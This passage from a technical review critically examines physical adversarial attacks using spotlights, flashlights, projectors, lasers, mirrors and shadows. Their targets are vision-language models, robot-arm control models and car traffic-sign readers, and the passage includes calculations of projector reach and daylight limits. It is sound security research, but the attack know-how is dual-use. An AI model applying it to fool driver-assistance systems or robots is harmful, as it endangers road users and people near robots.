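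They also suggest that larger models resist the light better, but their figures hardly support this. LLaVA-1.5, with 7 billion parameters, lost 22 points on captions, while InstructBLIP, with 4.1 billion, lost 17. The models also differ in their image encoders and training, so comparing six of them can't isolate the effect of size.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Light as Deception*, attacked the captioning models directly. They asked GPT-4o to suggest two colours and a direction of light that would suit each photograph, then relit the photograph with IC-Light. The attack is white-box and uses gradients in two steps, first to adjust the colours and their balance, then to change the image of the light pixel by pixel.

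They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures overlap with human-written captions. The table shows how each step affected BLIP-2 on 1,000 COCO images.

| What the optimizer could change | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original picture) | 1.330 |
| Colours and balance only | 1.136 |
| Pixels of the light image only | 0.868 |
| Both | 0.811 |

Only the first step resembles adjusting a lamp, and alone it caused a little over a third of the full drop. The second step needs fine control over the light at every point, and nobody tested whether a projector could reproduce the result. On questions about COCO pictures, the full attack reduced BLIP's accuracy from 86.5% to 58.3% and BLIP-2's from 56.8% to 40.3%.

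Yang and colleagues also started the optimizer from random colours instead of GPT-4o's suggestions, and the final score was nearly the same (0.829). This suggests that GPT-4o contributed little to the attack's strength, although they found that its colours looked more natural. The test doesn't show how well random light works on its own, because the optimizer improved the random colours too.

### A flashlight and a paper cut-out

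Only Zhao and colleagues tested their attack on these models in the physical world. They first recorded how the light from a coloured plastic sheet looked to the camera. Then they filmed an object with a phone on a tripod and computed a triangle on frames from the video, starting the search from the recorded colour. They cut the triangle out of paper using a protractor, put the paper and the sheet in front of a flashlight, and filmed the lit object for 5 to 7 seconds.

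For classification, they measured the share of frames that the model mislabelled. They report these rates beside example frames but don't give an overall average, the number of objects, the distance or the ambient light. The camera stayed still, so frames from the same video are nearly identical.

The models ranked differently in the physical tests than in the digital ones. With stored pictures, OpenAI CLIP was the easiest model to mislead and EVA-CLIP the hardest. With real light, attacks succeeded more often against EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP than against OpenAI CLIP. The physical tests used few objects, so this could be chance, but it is a reason not to use the digital success rates to predict results with real lamps.

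The only results for captions and questions are examples that the researchers picked from frames where the attack worked. Under the triangle, the caption "a bowl on a shelf" became "a coffee table with a built-in sink", and models mistook a backpack for a vase and a computer mouse for a remote control. These examples show that a flashlight can cause such errors, but not how often it does. The researchers also did not film the objects under a triangle of arbitrary shape and position for comparison.

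Zhao and colleagues call this the first physical attack on vision-language models. It may be the first to use light, but researchers had already misled such models with words placed in real scenes, so an attacker may not need light. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, a test of 99 vision-language models found that misleading text in the picture lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

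### A spotlight over a robot arm

The best physical measurements come from robots. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot arm movements. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) shone a coloured spotlight on the robot's workspace. The spotlight has six parameters: hue, saturation, brightness value, intensity, height and beam angle.

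The attack is black-box. The attacker uses 300 trials in a simulator to search for the light that makes the arm fail and stray farthest from its normal path, then uses the same light for every task. The table shows the share of tasks that SmolVLA, a small model of this kind, completed in 500 simulated attempts per set.

| Set of tasks | Ordinary light | Random spotlight | Optimized spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
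| LIBERO-Spatial | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| LIBERO-10 | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0.0% |

Random light, with a new setting for each attempt, caused most of the drop in success. Watanabe and colleagues also conclude that these models generalize so poorly that an attack needs little sophistication. SmolVLA, which was trained without any variation in colour or brightness, also completed between 0 and 10% of the tasks when the researchers turned the camera pictures grey. The optimized spotlight also reduced the success rate of OpenVLA, a larger model with 7 billion parameters, from 84.0% to 1.6% on the first set and to about 11% on the other two.

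The physical test used a real robot arm and a programmable lamp, and the cameras adjusted exposure and colour balance automatically. The researchers tried several red, green and blue spotlights from the simulator on the real robot and kept the most effective attack. SmolVLA put a red ball into a bin in 67.5% of 40 trials under ordinary light and in none under the spotlight. When it had to pick the red or the blue ball as instructed, its success rate fell from 78.8% to 21.3% over 80 trials. A second model, π0.5, fell from 77.5% to 25.0% on the first task and from 47.5% to 18.8% on the second. These trials compared the chosen spotlight only with ordinary light, so only the simulator results show how much of the drop comes from optimizing the spotlight.

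After retraining with random colour changes, SmolVLA did about as well under the spotlight as without it in the simulator, but it had also learned to ignore colour. On the real robot, it chose correctly between the red and blue balls in only 48.8% of trials under ordinary light, and 90% of its failures came from grasping the wrong ball.

Watanabe and colleagues therefore varied saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness but left the hue unchanged. In trials with the two balls, this version succeeded 95.0% of the time under ordinary light and 88.8% under the spotlight. The method helped π0.5 less. That model reached only 55.0% under the spotlight, but it often picked the wrong colour even before retraining. The researchers didn't test an attacker who computes a new light for the retrained model.

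### No tests with light on current commercial models

These studies tested only open models, which researchers can run themselves. The captioning models date from 2021 to early 2024 and are much smaller than the commercial systems of 2026. *VIPA*, the newest projector attack, targeted only ordinary classifiers. No one seems to have published a test of a lamp, projector, shadow or simulated lighting against a current commercial vision-language model.

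Digital attacks, which alter the pixels of a stored picture, can fool vision-language models. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates above 90% with small changes of this kind against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, then OpenAI's leading models. But a coarse patch of light is a very different disturbance, so the result is weak evidence about whether a flashlight would mislead these models or their successors.

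## Tests on commercial traffic sign recognition

Many cars on sale today recognize road signs and show them on the dashboard. Researchers have tested most light attacks on models that classify each image separately, but a car's camera captures a sign in many frames as the car approaches. The car's software can discard a label that appears in only one frame, or retain an earlier reading of the sign. The research car in *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), a test of printed patches on traffic lights, combines its detections with information from earlier frames, the positions of objects and a map. An attack can therefore succeed in most frames and still not change what the car does.

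### Printed attacks on four cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a study for the NDSS 2025 security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four production car models from brands that sell well in the United States. To avoid revealing which car is vulnerable, they listed five models, one of which they hadn't tested. They estimate that their tests cover at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023.

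All the attacks used printed patches or posters, rather than light, to try to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks, RP2 (2017), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022), because these were the only hiding attacks that had worked in the physical world on models unknown to the attacker. They computed the patterns on two research detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on them also working on the cars.

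The tests took place outdoors on sunny afternoons, at 25,000 to 30,000 lux. An attack succeeded if the car didn't display the sign correctly. Only two of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack succeeded, although the researchers report that an attack could work in every run against a vulnerable system. The FTE attack had fooled a commercial system in its original study, but it generally didn't fool these cars.

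UC Irvine, the researchers' university, said in a 2025 press release that such systems can be tricked into missing real signs or detecting signs that don't exist. The researchers tested the four cars only for missed signs and evaluated false signs on research models.

These results come from printed patterns, so applying them to light requires some inference. A car's memory for signs should affect every kind of attack, because it works on the detector's output, whatever caused the error. The success rates would probably differ, however. At 25,000 lux, a projector that adds 2,000 lux brightens a sign by only 8%, so it would probably have done worse than the printed patterns. A shadow or a mirror might have done better in such strong sunlight.

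Light attacks that depend on queries would also be hard to prepare on a real car. They often need hundreds of confidence scores, but a dashboard shows only whether the car has detected a sign, and a sign stored in the car's memory from one trial could spoil the next. The attacker would probably have to design the light using another model and hope that it also works on the car, as Wang and colleagues did with their printed attacks.

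### A sign that stays in memory

Wang and colleagues believe a major reason for the low success rate is a feature they call spatial memorization. Once the system detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until the car has finished reacting, for example by passing that location.

They found this by showing a car a stop sign for one second, hiding the sign and waiting 60 seconds. The car kept the sign in memory although it was out of the camera's view. A system that classified each frame separately would have dropped the sign almost at once.

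With spatial memorization, later misses don't cancel an earlier detection, so an attack that starts after the car has detected the sign can't erase that detection. If the system instead took a majority vote over recent frames, an attack that hid the sign for long enough would eventually make the misses outnumber the detections, and the system would stop registering the sign.

Memorization can't explain all the results, however. One of the four cars resisted every attack despite showing no memorization, and an attack fooled another car that did memorize signs. The patterns may have transferred poorly to most of the cars' networks. Any hiding attack that succeeded against a car with memorization must have kept it from registering the sign at any point in its approach.

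### Success over a whole approach

Wang and colleagues propose measures that cover a car's whole approach to a sign, whereas the usual attack success rate is an average over frames. They divide the road before the sign into segments of length v · t, where v is the car's speed and t is the shortest time in which the system can memorize a sign. At 40 km/h, the segments for a system that needs half a second would be about 5.6 metres long.

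A hiding attack has to work in every segment, because one successful detection is enough for the car to store the sign. An attack that makes a false sign appear has to work in only one. If fᵢ is the chance of success in segment i and the segments are independent, the chances over m segments are

hiding = f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₘ)

With five segments and a 50% chance of success in each, hiding a sign succeeds 3.1% of the time and a false sign succeeds 96.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues give a gap of the same size, 93.8 percentage points, to show how much harder hiding can be.

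The paper also concludes that, in theory, hiding a real sign is never easier than making a false one appear. This assumes that both attacks do equally well within a segment. The chance of hiding a sign is a product, so it can't be larger than its smallest factor, while the chance of a false sign can't be smaller than the largest fᵢ. The two chances are equal if there is only one segment. If a false sign hardly ever works in any segment, hiding a real one can still be easier.

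The average over frames can also mislead when success depends on distance. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an attack never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second, so its average success rate is 50%. A hiding attack with this pattern always fails because the car has already memorized the sign in the first half, while a false sign always succeeds.

When the researchers applied their system-level measures to earlier printed attacks on research models, the success rate of white-box hiding attacks fell from about 56% to about 7%. Hiding attacks that had to transfer to another model succeeded about 13% of the time. One design change that had seemed to raise the success rate by more than 20 percentage points raised it by only about 1. The ranking of attacks also changed. A hiding attack could look easier than a false sign from the same earlier study when judged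 by individual frames, but be much harder over a vehicle's whole approach.

These recalculated rates are estimates for research models combined with a memory, so they don't measure what any particular car would do. Nobody seems to have published the same calculation for attacks with light.

### From 77% of frames to a whole drive

In the outdoor test of *SLAP*, both detectors missed the projected stop sign in more than 77% of frames. Suppose a car checks 20 frames, a single detection is enough to store the sign, and the frames are independent. The chance that the attack hides the sign in all 20 is

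0.77²⁰ ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5%

The highest rate below 100% in the same study's indoor tests was 99.96%, for a small classifier in dim light. Over 100 frames, this gives

0.9996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96, or about 96%

Under these assumptions, an attack that works in about three quarters of frames is almost useless, while one that almost never fails is still dangerous over five times as many frames. An attack would need a success rate of about 96.6% per frame to have a 50% chance of hiding a sign for 20 frames.

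An attacker who wants the system to see a false sign benefits from the same arithmetic. If a pattern works in only 5% of frames, the chance that it works at least once in 20 independent frames is 64%.

Real frames aren't independent, because two frames taken a twentieth of a second apart show the sign at nearly the same size and angle and in similar light. A network that misses the sign in one will probably miss it in the next. This clustering of errors helps an attack that hides a sign. In the extreme case, the light would fool the car in every frame on 77% of drives and in no frame on the rest, so the chance of success would be 77% instead of 0.5%. For an attack that creates a false sign, clustering could lower the chance of success from 64% to as little as 5%.

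Differences between distances have the opposite effect. If the detector reliably detects the sign at some point in every approach, the attack never hides it for a whole drive, even if it is hidden in 77% of all frames. The share of drives in which the sign stays hidden throughout could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 77%. To narrow this range, researchers would have to report frame-by-frame results for each drive or count the drives in which the sign was never detected.

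The result also depends on how many detections the car needs before it stores a sign. The table shows how often a hiding attack with a 77% success rate per frame would succeed over 20 independent frames.

| Detections needed to store the sign | Hiding succeeds |
|---|---|
| One | 0.5% |
| Two in a row | 42% |
| Three in a row | 84% |

Ignoring brief detections protects a car from false signs but makes real signs much easier to hide. Wang and colleagues account for this in their measures with t, the time needed to memorize a sign. Their stop sign test shows that one second is enough for a car that memorizes signs, but an attacker would need to know whether a tenth of a second is also enough.

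### What a short flash can achieve

A flash that lasts one frame does almost nothing to hide a sign from a car with spatial memorization, which remembers a sign once it has read it. The light has to be on before the car can first read the sign, and it has to keep working until the car has passed or can no longer react in time. The short duration that researchers often present as an advantage of light attacks over stickers therefore helps little here. In the Oxford driving test, the reported results begin about 18 metres from the sign. If a car with spatial memorization had read the sign at 30 metres, it would have remembered it however well the projection worked afterwards.

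The attacker can still switch the light off between cars and leave nothing on the sign, which is an advantage over a sticker. But the light has to stay on for several seconds, during which other people may see it. The attack also has to work over a long stretch of road as the sign grows in the picture and the viewing angle changes. Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded by the beam*, describe a static laser attack that would help with this because it doesn't need the constant adjustment that earlier laser attacks required.

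A flash is much better suited to producing a false reading. If the light makes the system detect a false sign for long enough to store it, the car keeps that sign after the light has gone, when a person looking at the spot would find nothing there.

Most light attacks on signs make a model read one real sign as another. To work on a car, such an attack has to both produce the wrong reading and prevent the right one. A short flash early in the approach might be enough if the system keeps its first reading, but the light has to stay on until the end if a later reading replaces the first. The cardboard shadow produced the same wrong speed limit in 211 of 220 frames, which might be enough in either case, but the researchers tested it only on a small classifier.

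### False signs on two commercial systems

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested false signs on production cars, again with printed material. They used an image generator to make posters that look like street art or advertising but that detectors recognize as signs. On a sunny afternoon, they drove two cars from leading brands past posters placed ahead of the car or to the side, ten times for each scenario. The posters made the cars display a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning of children crossing.

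The attack succeeded in 97% of runs, which suggests one failure in 30 or 40 runs. As the theory predicts, this is far better than the result for hiding, which succeeded in two of 30 combinations. But the posters were also new and designed to transfer well, and the cars and signs were different, so memory may explain only part of the gap. The two teams share members, and there seems to be no independent replication of either result.

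The researchers moved the car away after each run so that a sign stored from an earlier run couldn't count as a new success. At night, the poster meant to look like a stop sign fooled YOLOv5 in only 47.8% of frames, but they argue that it could still fool a commercial system every time if the system remembers signs it has detected. They didn't test this on the cars at night.

The car also has to recognize a false sign early enough to respond. In a driving simulator, the new poster made the car stop in all ten runs, while three older kinds of false stop sign never did. Ma and colleagues explain that the older ones worked only at close range, which left the car too little time to react. An attacker using a flash of light would likewise have to produce a readable false sign while the car was still some distance away.

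### Visible light on production cars in 2025 and 2026

There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 in which visible light or a shadow on a sign fooled a production car's own sign reader. Manufacturers may have run such tests privately. *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) examined attacks that project or display pictures of objects to driver-assistance systems for a split second. These pictures imitate real objects rather than using a pattern that only a machine misreads.

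The closest recent test with visible light targets the camera instead of the sign. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) point a flashing lamp at a camera that, like many others, combines several exposures of different lengths into one picture. Some exposures receive much more of the lamp's light than others. The software that merges them is designed for steady light and can produce a picture that is far too dark.

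Domeke and colleagues tested a flashing lamp on a parked car with a comma 3X, a separately sold device that runs Openpilot. The 2-watt lamp flashed at the camera from 3 metres away. In 23.0% of frames, the area showing a traffic cone became severely darker, and the display stopped showing the path states seen in the trials without flashes. They don't claim to know which part of the software caused this. The attack seems to need darkness and a short distance, since in their simulations the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres and stayed below about 8% in daylight.

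*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes tests of an infrared display placed in front of real signs, at distances of 5 to 20 metres, but the targets were research classifiers such as ResNet-50.

*PaniCar* (2025) found that the flashing lights of emergency vehicles can disturb object detectors even without an attacker. The researchers recorded videos with commercial driver-assistance systems but ran four common detectors on the footage. They acknowledge that further work is needed to determine whether the findings apply to Tesla's own detectors.

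## Ambient light and distance: success in darkness and daylight

The tests on production cars used printed patterns in bright sunshine. Most attacks with light have been tested in easier conditions, such as a dim room or an evening street, often with the lamp a few metres from the object. The table compares the main physical tests. "Not reported" means a study doesn't appear to give the value, and a dash means there was no such test. The objects, models and definitions of success differ, so the percentages can't be used to rank the attacks.

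| Attack, year and model | Light source | Ambient light (lux) | Source to object | Camera to object | Success indoors or in the dark | Success outdoors | Conditions outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser beam, 2021, ResNet50 | Laser pointer | not reported | not reported | not reported | 100% | 77.43% | not reported |
| Laser spots, 2022, ResNet50 | Ten laser pointers | not reported | not reported | not reported | 100% | 80.56% | daytime |
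| Shadow on a sign, 2022, LISA-CNN | Flashlight or sun | not reported | not reported | not reported | 99% | 100% | sunshine |
| Reflected light, 2023, ResNet50 | Flashlight or mirror | not reported | not reported | 2 m | 87.5% | 81.25% | sunshine |
| Pattern on objects, 2020, ResNet-18 | Projector | not reported | 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 100% | – | – |
| Image on a stop sign, 2021, YOLOv3 | Projector | 120 | 2 m | 1–12 m | 100% | – | – |
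| Image on a stop sign, 2021, YOLOv3 | Projector | 600 | 2 m | 1–12 m | 17.8% | – | – |
| Image on a stop sign, 2021, YOLOv3 | Projector | 120 | 2 m | 7–18 m | – | over 77% | near sunset |
| Image on a toy car, 2024, YOLOv3 | Projector | 100 | 1.5 m | not reported | 59% | – | – |
| Image on a toy car, 2024, YOLOv3 | Projector | 500 | 1.5 m | not reported | 23% | – | – |

Only two of these studies measured the ambient light, and neither reports a success rate in light above 600 lux. The only outdoor success rate with a lux reading was measured shortly before sunset, at 120 lux, which is darker than the lecture theatre under its normal ceiling lights (180 lux). In the daylight measurements from Paris, an upright surface facing the sun typically received about 400 times as much light as the road sign in that outdoor test.

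"Outdoors" therefore describes the conditions poorly, and the time of day isn't much better. Lovisotto and colleagues cite about 400 lux for sunset on a clear day and 40 on an overcast one. *SwitchPatch* (2025) describes a printed patch whose effect the attacker changes by shining coloured light on it. In tests at around 2 p.m., 5 p.m. and 8 p.m., the patch worked better in poor light. But 5 p.m. can mean full daylight in June and darkness in December, so we can't place these results on the same scale as the projector tests. Measuring the light at the object's surface with the attacker's lamp on and then off would be enough to compare most of these studies.

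### How far a projector reaches

A projector's throw ratio T is its distance from the surface divided by the width of the picture. At distance D, the picture is D/T wide. If its aspect ratio (width divided by height) is A, it is D/(T · A) high and covers an area of D²/(T² · A). Dividing the projector's output Φ in lumens by this area gives the added light E in lux:

E = Φ · T² · A / D²

Solving for the distance gives

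D = T · √(Φ · A / E)

Lovisotto and colleagues estimated how far away two long-throw projectors could stand and still put 800 lux on the sign, which had been enough in 120 lux of ambient light. Their estimates were about 7.5 metres for a model with 5,000 lumens and a throw ratio of 2.93, and up to 13 metres for one with 12,000 lumens and a ratio of 3.02. The formula gives 9.3 and 14.8 metres for a 16:10 picture, and 7.3 and 11.7 metres for a square one. The published estimates lie between these values, so they agree reasonably well with the formula.

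Brighter projectors are an expensive way to gain distance. The larger model costs about 14 times as much as the smaller one and has 2.4 times the output, but reach grows only with the square root of output. Actual output can also be lower than the specification. The projector in the original experiment was rated at a maximum of 4,000 lumens, but the researchers measured about 2,200 in its default settings. If the two larger models fell short by the same proportion, their reach would drop from 7.5 and 13 metres to 5.6 and 9.6 metres.

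A narrower picture helps more, because most of the light misses the sign. In the original experiment, the projector's 2,200 lumens must have covered about 2.75 square metres to give 800 lux, and the stop sign took up 11% of that area. At 13 metres, the larger projector would cover 15 square metres and the sign would take up only 2%. With a lens that narrowed the whole picture to a 60-centimetre square, a projector would need only about 290 lumens to give 800 lux, if the lens lost no light. Lovisotto and colleagues mention that attackers could change the lens. In the dark, 13 metres therefore isn't a firm limit, because range depends partly on optics and aim.

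A larger target is harder to attack this way because the projected picture has to cover a larger area. Zhou and colleagues scale the distances in their toy-car experiment up to a real car, and the shortest is 15 metres. At that distance, by the formula, their 3,000-lumen projector would add only 23 to 34 lux, depending on the zoom. They suggest attacking when the ambient light is below 400 lux, but at 400 lux their projector would brighten a real car by no more than 9%. They would need about 300,000 lumens to match the light on the toy. A narrower lens would not help, because the pattern has to grow with the car.

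### The same image in daylight

For a given surface, the effect of a projection depends mainly on the ratio of added to ambient light. In the successful test this ratio was 800 to 120, or about 6.7. Lovisotto and colleagues give 18,000 lux for a sunny day. Keeping the same ratio would take

18,000 × 800 / 120 = 120,000 lux

This is 150 times the light they had, and about two and a half times what an upright surface facing the sun received in the Paris measurements. With the original lens at 2 metres, it would take a projector of about 330,000 lumens.

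Moving a strong projector closer doesn't solve the problem, because its picture becomes too small to cover the sign. If the ambient light is 150 times brighter, the projector's reach falls by a factor of about 12, so the 12,000-lumen model would have to stand about a metre from the sign instead of 13. At that distance, its whole picture would cover only 0.1 square metres, a third of the sign.

Some networks can be fooled with less projected light, but an office projector would still be too weak on a sunny day. YOLOv3 missed the sign in 96.5% of frames at 300 lux of ambient light, and LISA-CNN missed it in 98.4% at 440 lux. Keeping the same ratios of projected to ambient light in sunshine would take 48,000 and 33,000 lux from the projector, or 60 and 41 times what the researchers had.

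An overcast noon is much dimmer than direct sun, at roughly 1,000 to 2,000 lux. At 3 metres, the 12,000-lumen projector's picture is just large enough to cover the sign. By the formula, it would add about 19,000 lux, enough to keep the original ratio in ambient light of up to 2,900 lux. The smaller model could keep that ratio in up to about 1,100 lux. These are calculations for new equipment at full rated output, and nobody seems to have tested them. They suggest that direct sun rules out the projected image but overcast daylight does not necessarily do so. The attacker would still need to set up a large projector 3 metres from a road sign without being stopped.

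### Exposure and headlights

The exposure times from the indoor tests show why the ratio matters more than the amount of added light. As the ambient light rose from 120 to 600 lux, the webcam that recorded the projected colours automatically shortened its exposure from 33 milliseconds to 9. Five times as much ambient light reached the sign, but the sensor collected it for about a quarter of the time, so the ambient part of the recorded value changed fairly little. The projector's output stayed the same, and its part of the recorded value fell to about 27% of what it had been. (Changes in the sensor's gain would alter these figures somewhat.)

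Automatic exposure can also work against an attacker at night, when a projection can be too bright as well as too dim. If a camera sets its exposure for a dark road, all three colour channels may clip on a brightly lit sign. The camera then records the sign as plain white, without its lettering or the projected pattern. The model may still make an error, but no longer because of the optimized colours.

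Headlights cast more light on a sign as the car approaches. Ordinary headlights made no noticeable difference near Oxford. Lovisotto and colleagues left out high beams because stop signs are mainly in towns, where drivers seldom use high beams.

A rough calculation suggests that high beams could matter. A lamp's intensity in candela divided by the square of the distance in metres gives the lux on a surface. A high beam of 50,000 candela pointing straight at a sign would add 20 lux from 50 metres and 125 lux from 20 metres. This is much less than 800 lux from a projector, but road signs usually have a retroreflective coating, which sends light back towards its source. The car's camera sits close to the headlights and receives much of their returned light, while much of a roadside projector's light returns to the projector. The lux reading at the sign can therefore understate the headlights'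 effect on the picture, and a test with a handheld camera and no car would miss that effect.

### Measurements from 2025

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, varied ambient light and distance together. They projected a small pattern onto a toy car, filmed it, updated the pattern from the camera's picture and repeated this until the pattern had taken shape on the car itself. The target was again YOLOv3. They tested every combination of three projectors, three light levels, three camera distances and three angles, 81 runs in all, and recorded how far the detector's confidence fell.

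| Condition | Median fall in confidence |
|---|---|
| Ambient light of 100 lux | 12.67% |
| Ambient light of 200 lux | 10.56% |
| Ambient light of 400 lux | 8.86% |
| Projector of 1,800 lumens | 6.74% |
| Projector of 3,000 lumens | 9.18% |
| Projector of 6,000 lumens | 29.60% |
| Camera at 0.5 m | 0.65% |
| Camera at 1 m | 15.91% |
| Camera at 1.5 m | 76.53% |

Biton and colleagues' conclusion that the method is robust to changes in lighting is too strong. They base it on the lack of a statistically significant difference between light levels (p = 0.33), but failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there is none, and the median fell by 30% from the darkest setting to the brightest. They also tested a narrow range of light levels, up to 400 lux. The projected image on the stop sign had still worked well against YOLOv3 at 300 lux but failed in half of the frames at 440, so a study that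 ends at 400 could easily miss the point where an attack stops working.

The camera's distance had by far the largest effect, and the attack worked better as the camera moved away. The toy car was 33 centimetres long, and beyond 1.5 metres the detector missed it even without a pattern. At 1.5 metres the detector was probably already close to failing, so a small disturbance was enough. Brightness has little to do with this, because in clear air a lit surface looks equally bright from near and far, and only its size in the picture changes. On a road, a hiding attack would likewise be easier at long range, where the sign looks small, but it would still have to hide the sign as the car came closer.

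Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, covered a much wider range of light levels. They put a printed transparent film in front of an infrared flashlight. People can't see the infrared light, but a camera without an infrared filter records it, mostly in the red channel. They measured the resulting colour change on a traffic sign at 100 to 6,000 lux and used the measurements to simulate the attack.

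Hiding signs from the detector Faster R-CNN took about 5 queries on average at 10 lux, 11 at 2,000 and 596 at 5,000. Attacks meant to make GTSRB-CNN read a stop sign as a speed limit succeeded 69% of the time at 2,000 lux but only 15% at 4,000. Zimmer and colleagues also report success rates of up to 100% with real light, including from a car moving at up to 30 km/h.

These results show the same decline as the projector tests, but the lux values can't be applied to visible-light attacks. Lux measures only light that the human eye can see. Sunlight contains a lot of near-infrared light and white LED light contains almost none, so 1,000 lux of sunlight would weaken the effect of an infrared flashlight much more than 1,000 lux from LED office lamps would.

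No 2026 study seems to report how often visible light directed at an object fools a model at several measured levels of daylight. Zhao and colleagues shone a real flashlight on objects that year but don't state the ambient light level or the distance.

### Spots, beams and mirrors

A laser spot dims less with distance than a projected image because a laser beam widens slowly. The table compares a projector that adds 800 lux at 2 metres with a hypothetical 5-milliwatt laser pointer that emits 3 lumens of green light. The pointer's beam starts 3.5 millimetres wide and widens by 1 millimetre per metre, which is typical of such pointers.

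| Distance to the object | Width of the spot | Light in the spot (lux) | Light from the projector (lux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 5.5 mm | 126,000 | 800 |
| 5 m | 8.5 mm | 53,000 | 128 |
| 10 m | 13.5 mm | 21,000 | 32 |
| 20 m | 23.5 mm | 6,900 | 8 |

Between 2 and 20 metres, the projected image becomes 100 times dimmer, while the laser spot becomes only 18 times dimmer. Farther away, the laser also approaches the inverse-square law. The pointer could double the light in its spot from about 5 metres on a sign facing the sun, and from about 15 metres on a sign facing away from the sun. *Adversarial Laser Spot* therefore plausibly describes a real daytime effect, although the researchers didn't measure the light.

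The spot must also show up in the picture the model receives. In the small pictures used by the sign classifiers, each pixel averages the light over almost 2 centimetres of the sign. Shrinking the spot below that size doesn't help, because the pixel still receives the same 3 lumens. This light adds the equivalent of about 8,500 lux to one pixel, brightening it by 18% on a sign facing the sun and 80% on one facing away. For spots, the sign's distance from the camera can therefore matter as much as its distance from the laser.

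The laser beam simulation seems to assume that the camera sees the beam in the air, where it is much harder to see by day. Clean air scatters only about one part in 80,000 of green light per metre, in all directions. By a rough calculation, the pointer's beam seen from the side is ten million times dimmer than white paint under 18,000 lux. A long exposure can still record it in a dark room with a black background. Haze or smoke would make the beam much brighter, but by day the sun lights the haze too. If the laser beam's outdoor success rate of 77.43% came from a line visible in the air, the researchers must have worked in near darkness. If the light fell on the sign, they could have worked in brighter conditions. No lux reading is given, though one would have helped to settle which it was.

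Sunlight reflected from a flat mirror also stays bright over distance, although the patch loses its shape well before its centre dims. The edges blur by about 9 millimetres for each metre of distance, and the centre keeps its full brightness until the blur is as wide as the mirror. That happens at about 11 metres for a mirror 10 centimetres wide and at about 32 metres for one 30 centimetres wide.

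### Why shadows need the sun

The strength of a shadow depends on how much light the card blocks compared with how much still reaches the sign. If an overcast sky lights the sign evenly from all directions in front of it, a 30-centimetre square card one metre away blocks only about 3% of the light reaching any point on the sign. The faintest shadow that Zhong and colleagues tested, with a k of 0.70, removed more than half of the light.

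The card would have to hang within about 17 centimetres of the sign to remove half of the light under such a sky. Even then, its shadow would fade gradually towards the edges, without the sharp outline that the search had optimized. Clouds therefore make a projector attack easier but prevent a shadow attack from working. An outdoor photograph is no more informative for shadows than for projectors. For a shadow, researchers would instead need to measure the light inside it and just beside it.

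After dark, headlights can also weaken a shadow, which the flashlight test in the stairwell couldn't show. Suppose a lamp puts 200 lux on a road sign and the shadow leaves 15% of that, or 30 lux. If an approaching car adds 125 lux to the whole sign, the shaded part receives 155 lux and the rest 325. The shaded part then gets 48% as much light as the rest, which makes the shadow fainter than any in the published tests. The sign's retroreflective coating strengthens the effect of the headlights further.

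## How light compares with printed patches

Most light studies present their method as an alternative to stickers, which stay on the object where anyone can find them. Few researchers have directly tested whether light is as effective as print. The usual benchmark for print is *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues. They put stickers on a real stop sign to make LISA-CNN classify it as a 45 speed limit sign and GTSRB-CNN classify it as an 80 speed limit sign.

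### Stickers on a stop sign

The attack is white-box. The optimizer first alters the whole sign, with a penalty that favours changing few pixels, which shows where the classifier is most sensitive. The researchers then place sticker shapes in those areas and compute the pattern again:

choose δ to minimize λ · ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J( f( xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ) ), chosen label )

Here δ is the change in colour, and the mask M is 1 inside the stickers and 0 elsewhere. The pictures xᵢ show the sign from different distances and angles, and Tᵢ turns and scales the stickers to match each one. J falls as the output of the network f gets closer to the chosen label. NPS, the non-printability score, keeps the colours within the printer's range, much as a projection model does for a projector. For each colour in the stickers, it multiplies the distances to all printable colours, so the product is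 zero if the printer can produce that colour exactly.

The researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions between 1.5 and 12 metres away, then filmed it from a car that started about 76 metres away and drove at up to 32 km/h. They counted a success only when the classifier gave the sign the label they had chosen.

| Printed attack on a stop sign | Classifier | 15 fixed positions | From the car |
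|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers like abstract art | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers like graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | – |
| Stickers like abstract art | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti failed at five of the eight positions within about 3 metres and at none of the seven farther away. Eykholt and colleagues counted a photograph only if the classifier identified the plain sign correctly from the same position, a check that many light studies lack. But they cropped each picture by hand. With partly random crops, the art stickers produced the chosen label on LISA-CNN in only 70% of cases, though 90% gave some wrong label.

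*Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) reports an independent replication of the art sticker attack. The network misclassified every picture, and in 95.56% of them it gave the label the attacker had chosen. The replication used the same trained copy of LISA-CNN, so it confirms that the stickers work but doesn't show that another network would be as easy to fool.

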